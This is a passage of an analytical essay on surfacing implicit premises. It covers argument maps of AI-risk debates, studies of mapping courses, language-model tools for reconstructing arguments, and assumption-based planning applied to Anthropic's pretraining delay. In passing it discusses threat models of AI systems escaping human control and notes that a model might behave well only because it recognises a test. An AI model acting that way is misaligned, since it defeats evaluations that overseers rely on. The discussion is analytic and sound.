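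Readers also found omissions. One noticed that the diagram had no boxes for how soon AGI will arrive or whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Another asked why no arrow ran from having many useful AI services to being able to correct mistakes along the way, since better tools should make correction easier. The makers had good reasons for some omissions. They were covering only part of the debate, and one cited a "clutter budget" to explain why a weak connection had no arrow.

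Cottier and Shah deliberately left out claims that seemed important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. That makes sense for a map meant to help those researchers discuss their disagreements. But this omission matters more for anyone looking for implicit premises, since a newcomer who doubts such claims would not find them on the diagram.

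The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a report by a larger team, extends the 2019 diagram using a literature review and discussions with experts. It begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers possible routes to very capable AI and how its abilities might grow afterwards. Other parts cover whether training could produce systems that search for ways to achieve their own goals, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. The analogies are a useful addition because someone who compares AI with the evolution of human intelligence may have different expectations than someone who compares it with earlier machines, and neither may mention the comparison when they argue about safety.

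The team also wanted to turn the map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities for the disputed claims, and software would use them to calculate how likely each kind of catastrophe was. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that could accept these probabilities, but collecting them was harder.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, in which the project's members describe their plan, explains that experts first have to mean the same things by the same words. Asking them when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if they define it differently or reject the concept. The team therefore used an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explain their choices as they go. When the paper was written, the team had tried this only among themselves, not with outside experts, and had found no way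 to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion.

Members of the project later published a working numerical model, described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. It covers Carlsmith's six-premise argument and some general considerations about how far to trust such predictions, but not the whole map, so the quantitative version the team had planned appears to have remained unfinished. The amount of work involved may be one reason. The *Preface* to *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a later attempt to have software build such models, calls the original team's approach "arduously manual".

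Even the smaller model had problems with the wording of its premises. Participants at a workshop on it agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague and suggested replacing it with more measurable skills, such as hacking or economic manipulation. Several wanted to split the premise that alignment is hard into two claims, one about how likely people are to build misaligned systems and the other about how difficult aligned ones are to build. A developer might build a misaligned system through carelessness even if building an aligned one were easy. People can agree that "alignment is hard" without noticing the difference, but they need to know which claim they are judging before they can give a probability.

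### Do courses in mapping raise test scores?

These maps were useful to some of the people who made and read them, but that is weak evidence that mapping improves reasoning in general. Most of the evidence on that question comes from university courses. Researchers usually report the results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups, or between two tests, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.7 between two groups means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scored above about 76% of the other group.

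Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar that 105 first-year Princeton students took between 2013 and 2017, in classes of fifteen. In each session, students worked in pairs or threes to map passages from philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis, while three instructors went round helping. The instructors rarely explained the readings. Students also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and revised their maps after receiving comments. The control group was 56 other first-year students. The researchers focused on recruiting people who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place.

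Both groups took a set of LSAT Logical Reasoning questions at the start of the semester and a different set 85 days later. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students answered 0.5 more. The effect size for this difference was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).

The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. The seminar students started slightly lower, with 15.9 correct answers against 17.4, and students with low first scores tended to improve more. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for first scores, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still hard to attribute to chance. The adjustment can't account for differences that the first test did not measure, such as how keen students were to do well on the second.

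The researchers also compared essays that the 15 seminar students and students on a large introductory philosophy course wrote for one unit, on the same topics and after the same readings. A grader marked the 15 seminar essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. The seminar essays were better structured, more accurate and showed a better understanding of the arguments, with an overall effect size of 0.87 and a wide confidence interval of 0.26 to 1.48. However, the students had chosen their courses, and people who apply for a small seminar on analysing arguments may write better philosophy essays to begin with.

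Van Gelder pools 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. In each study, students took a critical thinking test before and after the course. The average effect size was about 0.7 overall and 0.85 in the 15 studies of intensive courses, where mapping was the main activity and skilled instructors set plenty of homework.

Students might have improved without any mapping, so van Gelder compares the results with those of other reviews, which found gains of about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from college critical thinking courses of all kinds. On these figures, a mapping course adds about 0.6 to the effect of being at university and produces roughly twice the gain of a typical critical thinking course. But the comparison is between different students taking different tests, and teachers willing to try a demanding new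 method may be better than average whatever they teach. Van Gelder, who helped to develop mapping software, acknowledges that as of 2015 nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with mapping or a similar course without it.

The choice of test matters too. According to Cullen and colleagues, most earlier studies of mapping used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. They criticise it because its questions don't measure a single skill consistently and its two versions share some items. When students in other recent studies took both this test and the LSAT, the effect on the LSAT was a third as large. If the same ratio held, van Gelder's average effect would be about 0.23 on the LSAT. The Princeton seminar's effect was far larger, perhaps because of its difficult texts and frequent feedback, or because its students differed from those in the other studies.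 A university that used the same software without three instructors per class should probably expect a smaller effect than Princeton's.

Later reviews have not removed these doubts. *Charting the field* (2025) examined 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. It classed 34 as quasi-experiments, which test the effect of a course or tool without fully random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies used many different tests and assignments, so their results are hard to combine.

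A meta-analysis of 14 studies, published in *Technology, Knowledge and Learning* in May 2026, found that argument-mapping tools had significant benefits for critical thinking and academic writing, according to FDU (2026), the American university whose Vancouver campus employs one of the authors. The benefits were greatest for multilingual students and people learning English, and greater when teachers used the tools for focused, guided work than throughout a course. That is a little surprising, given van Gelder's finding that more intensive courses produced larger gains. The two reviews may be measuring different effects, since a few well-guided exercises could be ideal for planning an essay in a second language, while general reasoning skills take months of practice.

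Together, the studies make it likely that a good course in mapping improves students' scores, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. Overall scores also don't measure how much better students became at finding implicit premises, because only some LSAT questions ask for an unstated assumption.

### Does the diagram itself help?

Cullen and colleagues accept that their study cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the rest of the mapping course. The Princeton students who took the course spent about 66 hours on problem sets over 12 weeks, discussed arguments in small groups and got detailed comments on their work. The control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams.

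Van Gelder argues that argument mapping should help people build reasoning skills, because reasoning is complex and visualisation generally helps people cope with complexity. The accompanying map adds a third premise, left implicit in the text, that argument mapping is the visualisation of reasoning.

The map still needs the premise that practice with diagrams builds a skill people keep when the diagram is gone. A diagram might help people follow an argument while they are looking at it but leave them no better at reasoning the next day. Van Gelder suggests that the skill could last because students form mental templates for the structure of arguments and use them later, but notes that there has been little research on the causes.

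A good test of argument mapping would give two groups the same teaching and vary only the format. Cullen and colleagues were running laboratory experiments of this kind in 2018. They taught beginners to analyse arguments using either diagrams or prose, then had them read short texts and answer multiple-choice questions about the logical structure of each text. While answering, one group could look at diagrams of the arguments and the other could look at matching written descriptions. If diagrams help, the diagram group should score higher and improve more. Equal scores would suggest that students benefit from the analysis, however it is presented.

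Some related results point towards the second possibility. *Charting the field* describes work by Dwyer and colleagues, who found that students remembered more of an argument after making either a map or a hierarchical outline of it than after writing a summary. An outline has no brackets or colours and, like the indented list used earlier for the running example, only shows which claims belong under which. Sorting the claims may therefore account for much of the benefit, although remembering an argument is a different task from noticing what it leaves out.

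The benefit of a structured tool may also depend on who uses it. *Viat-Map vs Open-Ended Toulmin Arguments* (2025) compared the mapping tool Viat-Map with a freer exercise among people learning English. In the freer exercise, learners wrote arguments in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format, which separates a claim from its evidence and from the principle connecting them. The less proficient learners seemed to gain more from the tool, while the more proficient ones improved little with either method. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.06 in one analysis and 0.045 in another). If the pattern is real, experts may also gain less from such a tool, because they may already organise arguments in their heads.

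### Does mapping help experts judge a contested forecast?

An LSAT question comes with a short passage and five answers, and the examiners know which answer is right. Someone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe has to decide which considerations matter, find evidence about them, and judge how likely each premise is. Mapping might help with the first of these tasks but not the other two. A person could map the running example well and still be badly wrong about whether AI systems will have conflicting aims.

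Most of the research involves students, but Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, mention before-and-after studies of mapping with intelligence analysts, whose work includes judging uncertain claims. These studies looked at the benefits of teaching, so they support the view that professionals can learn from a mapping course. However, an analyst's score on a reasoning test is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts.

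*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued about it for decades. After a project built a decision model that focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. The case suggests that laying out assumptions can help people with opposed interests reach a decision. But there was no comparison group, the model was not an argument map, and agreeing on a plan is different from predicting correctly.

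The MTAIR project dealt more directly with AI risk, but its card-sorting exercise was designed to find out what experts meant by their terms. It did not test whether seeing a map made anyone's estimates more accurate. The Princeton study and the 26 studies that van Gelder pooled did not test this either, since they measured reasoning and writing.

Researchers could directly test whether argument mapping improves forecasts by giving forecasters disputed questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test. They could randomly assign the forecasters to spend equal time either mapping the arguments or writing about them in prose, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Applying a good result to AI catastrophe would still require the premise that a method that works for short-term questions also works for questions about events that have never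 happened.

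## Using language models to find implicit premises

Mapping a long argument by hand can take hours. A language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text, can suggest an implicit premise in seconds. Its suggestions usually sound reasonable, but the argument may not need them. Researchers have tried checking them with logic software and with other language models. So far, the results show that these systems can produce arguments that look complete, but provide much less evidence about whether they find the right premises.

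### Feng and Hunter's pipeline

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combine a language model with a logic solver. Their system, published in March, works in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a stated premise and a claim. It writes one, two or three short statements leading from the premise to the claim.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into a formula in propositional logic. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two basic statements, called atoms: the tiger walks, and the walking happens in the cage.
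3. Another program compares the atoms in the premises with those in the claim, and treats two atoms as the same if their wording is similar enough. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" have a similarity of about 0.85, so with a threshold of 0.6 they count as the same. A further model looks for matched atoms that conflict, such as walking and sleeping.
4. A solver checks whether the premises could be true while the claim is false. If they couldn't, the claim follows.

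The third step adds implicit premises of its own. "A tiger is moving" follows from "A tiger is walking" only because whatever walks moves. That premise is true, but the program accepts the match because the words are similar. In the running example, the program might also match "people stop supervising AI systems" with "people lose control of AI systems", although people could stop supervising a system and still be able to switch it off. The program records its matches, so a user can inspect them.

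Feng and Hunter tested the system on two existing datasets. ARCT contains short arguments. In one, the writer enjoys reading comment sections and concludes that they have not failed. ANLI contains pairs of events from incomplete stories. One such event is a piano teacher spending the morning with coffee and a book. Each item comes with one statement that connects its two parts and another that doesn't. The table gives the percentage of 250 items for which the solver found that the claim followed, when that was the correct answer.

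| Connecting statements supplied | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One from the language model | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two from the language model | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three from the language model | 56.0% | 71.6% |

Scores rose as the model wrote more steps, but the first two rows show that the datasets' connecting statements, which are correct by definition, hardly helped. For the argument about comment sections, the dataset supplies the premise that they are a welcome distraction from work. A person can see the connection, but the solver needs something that resembles "have not failed". The formulas join atoms using only "and" and "not", so a claim generally follows when the premises contain a close match for each of its parts. A longer chain is more likely to contain these matches. So the generated statements may have scored better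 because their wording was closer to the claim's, not because they were better premises.

A system could score 100% on this measure by always answering "follows". Feng and Hunter therefore also report F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases and have a maximum of 1. On ARCT, the F1 score for recognising claims that follow rose from 0.21 with the dataset's own premises to 0.58 with three generated steps. The score for recognising claims that don't follow stayed around 0.7, so the longer chains did not simply lead the solver to answer "follows" every time. These are the best scores from a range of similarity thresholds tried on the same items, so they are probably somewhat too high.

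### A bridge to either conclusion

The March system prompts a language model to write two chains of reasoning from the same premise, one leading to the claim and the other to something that is neutral towards the claim or contradicts it. Given the running example's premise that AI systems will become far more capable than people, the model could write "More capable systems resist correction. People cannot overpower more capable systems." For the second chain, it could write "More capable systems understand instructions better. Better understanding makes systems easier to control." Since the model can write both chains fluently, fluency is not evidence that the original inference is good.

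For the generated chains, the correct answer is "follows" if the prompt asked for a helpful chain and "doesn't follow" if it asked for an unhelpful one. The scores therefore measure how well the solver can tell which kind of prompt produced a chain, not whether the premises are true or whether the person who made the argument would accept them.

The second chain is still useful to an analyst because it shows which claims a critic would need. Asking only for premises that complete the original argument would not show this. Here, the two chains point to a disagreement about whether capability makes systems harder or easier to correct.

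In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (August 2026), Feng and Hunter tell the language model whether a premise supports or contradicts a claim, and the model then writes statements to explain that relation. This is reasonable for filling in the links of an existing argument map, but it can't show whether a link belongs there, because the prompt already specifies the relation.

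The August test used 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, divided equally among support, contradiction and no relation. Guessing would get about 33% right. The system got about 43% with no implicit premise, 51% with one, and 55.5% with the first four steps of a longer chain. Adding a fifth step slightly lowered the score. The system misclassified over 40% of the pairs even when the language model had the answer, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in translating and matching the sentences.

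A longer chain of implicit premises commits the speaker to more claims they may never have had in mind. In one example, the stated premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way of handling rubbish. When asked for a single implicit premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for six, it began with odour as a sign of poor decomposition, then went through harmful gases, air pollution and damage to health before reaching inadequate waste management. Someone could accept the single premise and reject the chain, since a smell can be unpleasant without making anyone ill.

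### Reconstructing whole arguments

Feng and Hunter's systems work on one premise and one claim at a time. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAAR, a system that handles arguments several paragraphs long. A language model first looks for fallacies and drafts a list of premises and a conclusion. A solver then checks the logic and removes unused premises, and a language model judges whether the result is accurate, includes every necessary premise and leaves out unnecessary ones. The accuracy check catches premises that are too general, such as "All medicines reduce cold symptoms" when the argument needs only the claim that a particular medicine does. If the draft fails, the system revises it and tries again.

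Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from sources including debating handbooks and newspaper columns. Language models wrote about 60% of the arguments. On average, the reconstructions had about eight premises, 41% of them implicit. In the quality test, all of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, compared with 81% of those from GPT-5.2, the best model working from a prompt alone.

Perfect validity is less impressive than it sounds, because the system sends invalid drafts back for revision and can make an argument valid just by adding the conditional "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." GAAR and GPT-5.2 were nearly level on faithfulness to the original text, with GPT-5.2 winning 48.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which GAAR also used to write its reconstructions. It agreed with human judgments 89.5% of the time in a separate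 check, but it could still be biased towards its own style.

Ryu and colleagues also found that training language models on these reconstructions improved their performance on seven critical thinking tasks. This is evidence that reconstruction is a useful exercise, though the study trained models rather than people.

### People disagree about what is missing

We can compare a system's premises with the right ones only if people agree on what those are. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied this agreement in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, using 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 or immigration. At least three trained annotators read each tweet and decided whether it contained an enthymeme. Those who found one wrote out the argument and its missing part.

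Any argument becomes valid if you add a conditional from its premises to its conclusion, so Pastor and Oostdijk also required each reconstruction to fit a recognisable argument scheme, such as relying on someone in a position to know. The missing part also had to take a stance on one of the two topics. By majority vote, about 30% of the tweets had an implicit premise and 4% had an implicit conclusion. The rest counted as having neither, although many might contain gaps that the narrow definition excluded.

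Annotators agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme and 0.45 when annotators also had to say whether the missing part was a premise or a conclusion. The second figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, mostly depending on who was annotating.

Some disagreements came from tiredness, since annotators found more than two hours of this work a day excruciating. Others came from reasonable differences in interpretation. For example, one tweet accused officials of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that such conduct is an outrage requiring action, another supplied a broader premise about manipulating data to serve an agenda of control, and a third saw no enthymeme.

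Pastor and Oostdijk then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect enthymemes without writing the missing part. On 149 new tweets, it was right 67% of the time when trained on the majority's answers and 69% when trained on probabilities that reflected the disagreement. Always answering "no enthymeme" would have been right about 65% of the time. The second version found more of the enthymemes (71% compared with 61%), but nearly half of the tweets it flagged had none. The two versions also differed in their training method, so the improvement may not come entirely from preserving disagreement.

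Larger and newer models would probably do better at this task. But if careful readers disagree about which premise a vague sentence leaves out, a better model can't settle the question. In that case, several reconstructions with their differences marked would be more useful than one confident answer.

### AMTAIR and arguments about AI risk

AMTAIR applies language models directly to arguments about AI catastrophe. Valentin Meyer developed it for a 2025 master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, partly to speed up the manual work of the MTAIR project. AMTAIR turns a text into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

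The system works in two stages so that a person can check the structure before any probabilities are added. First, a language model identifies the events or conditions that the text discusses and records which influence which. The software then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and a language model answers each question from the text. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their eight combinations. Few authors supply that many, so the model has to interpret words such as "likely" as probabilities, and the system fills the remaining gaps with values that assume as little as possible. Those values are further implicit premises, and a reader of the finished network could easily mistake them for the author's own estimates.

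Meyer's main example was Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, the system produced a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows in minutes, and Meyer estimates that an expert might need days. Two people also extracted the argument by hand. Meyer reports that the system consistently found the same main chain from capabilities through deployment to catastrophe, and that its probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations. However, the chapter gives no accuracy score for Carlsmith's argument.

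For well-structured arguments more generally, an appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, reports structural F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.80, with probabilities within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. These figures warrant caution because the main chapter says that comprehensive validation "remains future work" and describes only expected results. The comparison with humans also relies on only two extractors, who agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal relationships but whose probabilities for another paper about AI risk differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

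The appendix reports that AMTAIR's failures cluster around arguments that rely on unstated background knowledge. The *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might record a claim about alignment and a claim about incentives without connecting them.

As on Cottier and Shah's diagram, even a correct arrow can leave the reason for it unstated. Missing arrows matter too, because a Bayesian network treats variables as independent unless its arrows connect them in some way. AMTAIR can give an analyst a quick first map of a long report, but the analyst still has to look for the premises behind the arrows. One way to start, suggested in the instructions to the language model, is to run the extraction several times on the same text and look for places where the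 results differ. The text is often ambiguous there, but this method won't reveal a premise that every extraction misses.

### Do these tools improve people's reasoning?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether a tool that finds implicit premises improves its users' reasoning. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) notes that experimental evidence is limited even on the broader question of how language models affect critical thinking. Earlier surveys found that frequent users of AI tools reported weaker critical thinking, but these surveys relied on self-reports instead of measuring critical thinking, and weaker thinkers may use the tools more.

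A few recent projects are closely related. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes a prompt that asks users to identify the assumptions behind steps in an AI-generated plan. The experiment concerns trust, overreliance and how critically people feel they are thinking, not whether they get better at finding premises. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a writing tool that extracts the structure of an essay's argument, including unsupported claims and reasons that support a claim only in combination, and then questions the writer about it. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), junior researchers read papers alongside comments from simulated peers. The study reports that this fostered their critical thinking, but the comments were not specifically about implicit premises.

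Students in argument mapping courses spend many hours finding premises themselves, and a tool that supplies the premises removes that practice. It might help someone analyse one argument without making them better at analysing others on their own. A tool that has users look for premises before it shows its own answer would preserve more of the practice, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

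## Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the claims about the future that a plan depends on, and for preparing in case they turn out false. Much current writing about AI catastrophe consists of plans to prevent one, and plans have implicit premises just as arguments do. For example, a developer who sets aside a month to test a model before releasing it assumes that a month of tests can reveal the problems that matter.

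RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, developed the method for the US Army. The book *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) dates it to 1987, when James Dewar and Morlie Levin were working on an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The exercise had relied on extending current trends into a probable future. Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and Cold War trends were no longer much use for predicting what would come next. A RAND report also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argued that when no single future is very likely, planners should start from what their existing plan takes for granted, which is something they can know.

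### The five steps

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. The 1993 report defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies a plan. The definition applies however certain the assertion seems, because planners often mistake a firm judgement for a fact. Dewar's book gives the example of a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio on Friday, which assumes that both people are free, the restaurant has a table, the weather will be warm and the car will start.

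The second step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a great deal preparing to, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and its whole concept of operations depended on that.

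An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Dewar tells of US officers who met in 1940 to imagine how a conflict might begin, and dismissed out of hand the suggestion of a Japanese air attack on a navy base in Hawaii. Asking whether an event *could* happen is meant to stop planners from dismissing it so early, though they can misjudge plausibility too.

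The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that a vulnerable assumption is failing. For the dinner, a rain forecast on Friday morning is a signpost. Rain on the patio at eight o'clock is not a useful one, because it comes too late to book a table indoors. The 1993 report adds that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not result from an attempt to mislead.

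The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to make an assumption come true, such as taking an unreliable car to a garage before Friday. A hedging action prepares for the assumption failing anyway, such as asking a neighbour now whether their car will be free. Hedges are harder to think of, so Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining that the assumption has already failed and asking what the planners would wish they had done. This resembles a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why.

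### Techniques for finding implicit assumptions

The easiest technique is to search the plan for certain words. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an anonymous summary of the book, recommends looking for "will", which often marks a prediction that the planners have stopped questioning, and "must", which marks something they think they have no choice about. The summary treats every "will" as load-bearing, but Dewar holds that most of the dozens or hundreds of assumptions in a serious plan are either harmless if false or in no danger of being false.

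Planners can find unwritten assumptions, which a word search would miss, by looking for a missing "therefore". Ideally, each action in a plan would follow from a stated belief, in the form "The world will be like this, therefore we will do that." When the plan states no such belief for an action, planners have to work out what the world would need to be like for the action to make sense. Dewar and colleagues advise starting with statements that reflect a real choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is informative because an army could stress defence instead, but "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is uninformative because no army would aim for the opposite.

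Another technique is to show the list to someone who didn't write the plan and tell them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. Newcomers tend to add something that seems obvious to them. According to Dewar, planners discover some of the most critical implicit assumptions this way.

In the Rip Van Winkle technique, a planner imagines waking up after twenty years and having ten yes-or-no questions to find out whether the organisation has thrived. The limit discourages trivial questions. *Assumption-Based Planning*, an essay in the Substack newsletter The Lateral Lens, adds the rule that no question may depend on the answer to an earlier one, which keeps people focused on long-range issues.

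Planners should also check for assumptions that the planning itself has introduced. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a new way. Interest rates weren't part of the company's original market analysis, but the new plan may depend on them staying stable for three years.

For the Army exercise, the RAND team read the planning documents and interviewed the people who wrote them. They agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. The report prints nine of the 23 as examples and concludes that, of these, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

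### Using the method on an argument

Dewar describes the method as a "post-planning" tool, for use on a plan that already exists. The running example, about AI systems and loss of control, contains no actions, so some of the steps have to change.

The test for a load-bearing assumption carries over easily, because the negation test does the same job for an argument.

Dewar and colleagues point out that every assumption is vulnerable if the plan has no end date, and the running example has none. Adding one, such as "by 2040", lets the analyst ask which events could overturn a premise before then. But some premises don't depend on events. For example, nothing that happens before 2040 will change whether a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. For these premises, the analyst has to ask how well anyone knows whether they are true.

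In an argument, the counterpart of a signpost is an observation that should change a person's confidence in the conclusion. The counterpart of a hedge is a weaker conclusion that would still hold without one of the premises, such as "People will lose control of some AI systems for a time." Shaping actions have no counterpart, because working to make a premise true is not evidence that it is true.

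In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues at RAND applied assumption-based planning to rival strategies in a public debate, where both experts and citizens had trouble weighing the options. This is closer to the debate about AI than an organisation's review of its own plan, though the study still compared plans rather than arguments.

### Anthropic's delay: what the plan assumes

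On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it can improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

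*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states several of the plan's assumptions openly, and looking for missing "therefores" reveals more. The table's last column gives the test for whether each assumption is load-bearing.

| Assumption | Stated? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The size of the risk depends heavily on developers' and governments' choices. | Yes | More careful work would make little difference. |
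| 2. Stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. | Yes | A much longer pause becomes an option. |
| 3. Other companies tend to copy responsible practices. | Yes | Anthropic still gains time to work on its own model. |
| 4. A few weeks of extra work can noticeably improve alignment and security. | No | The delay has to grow or achieves little. |
| 5. Anthropic can tell in January whether they have improved enough. | No | The company has no sound basis for starting the run. |
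| 6. The next pretraining run is a main source of danger, compared with research on existing models. | No | The company is delaying the wrong thing. |
| 7. No less careful rival will take a decisive lead in the meantime. | No | The delay may increase the overall risk. |

Assumption 3 matters greatly to Amodei's wider strategy, which relies on a "Race to the Top" in safety, but this delay would make sense without it. Assumption 4 is load-bearing, but the plan already allows for its failure because the company can extend the delay. That only helps if the company can recognise that it needs an extension. Assumptions 5, 6 and 7, in that order, therefore seem most worth watching over the next six months.

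**Assumption 5, knowing when to start.** A test can mislead if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's. A good signpost would be a written opinion, due before the run begins, in which the evaluators disagree that the company has met its new standard. If they are unconvinced in January, expensive computers could sit idle, and the company would have to answer to investors, having first sold shares to the public in November. Its managers can hedge in December by finding other work for the computers and warning investors that the run might not start until spring.

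**Assumption 6, delaying the right thing.** Research continues during the delay. One commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. It would be a signpost if the company's best internal model improved as fast during the delay as before it. As a hedge, Anthropic could apply the security and monitoring planned for its next model to its existing models now, in case they develop dangerous abilities first.

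**Assumption 7, the rivals.** Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that small. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Better security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is partly a shaping action here, because stealing them could erase the lead overnight.

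A signpost for assumption 7 is hard to find, since a rival may release a model publicly months after building it. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing common limits on it. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that developers could game the measure, for instance with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Pachocki also notes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses progress outside pretraining. With such poor warning, the plan has to rely more on hedging. Anthropic could publish its safety methods as it develops them, so that a rival who takes the lead can use them.

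### What the plan's critics assume

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) attributes to Amodei a further implicit premise that the risk can become very small without international coordination. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The reading is plausible because Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small and spends little of the essay on other countries. But it isn't certain, because Amodei's summary of the earlier essay in the series includes coordination with China as one of three steps.

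Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In Ennis's terms, Amodei states assumption 1 and the optimism that goes with it but gives no backup for them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects mainly to another part of the plan. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström compares this with driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison implicitly assumes that stopping the car keeps the passengers safe. Amodei thinks other developers would continue towards the same danger, which threatens everyone. The two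 therefore disagree about assumption 2, though they could agree entirely about how hard the danger is to see.

The most specific criticism comes from Lifland, who reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

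Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest takeoff model themselves. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Sixty days is the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require. They explain that the delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

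The two-to-three-day estimate can go through the same procedure as Amodei's plan. Its stated assumption is that research and development don't stop. At least three others are less visible:

- Research goes nearly as fast without the new model. Presumably the January run can also use whatever researchers discover in the meantime, and so makes up most of the lost time.
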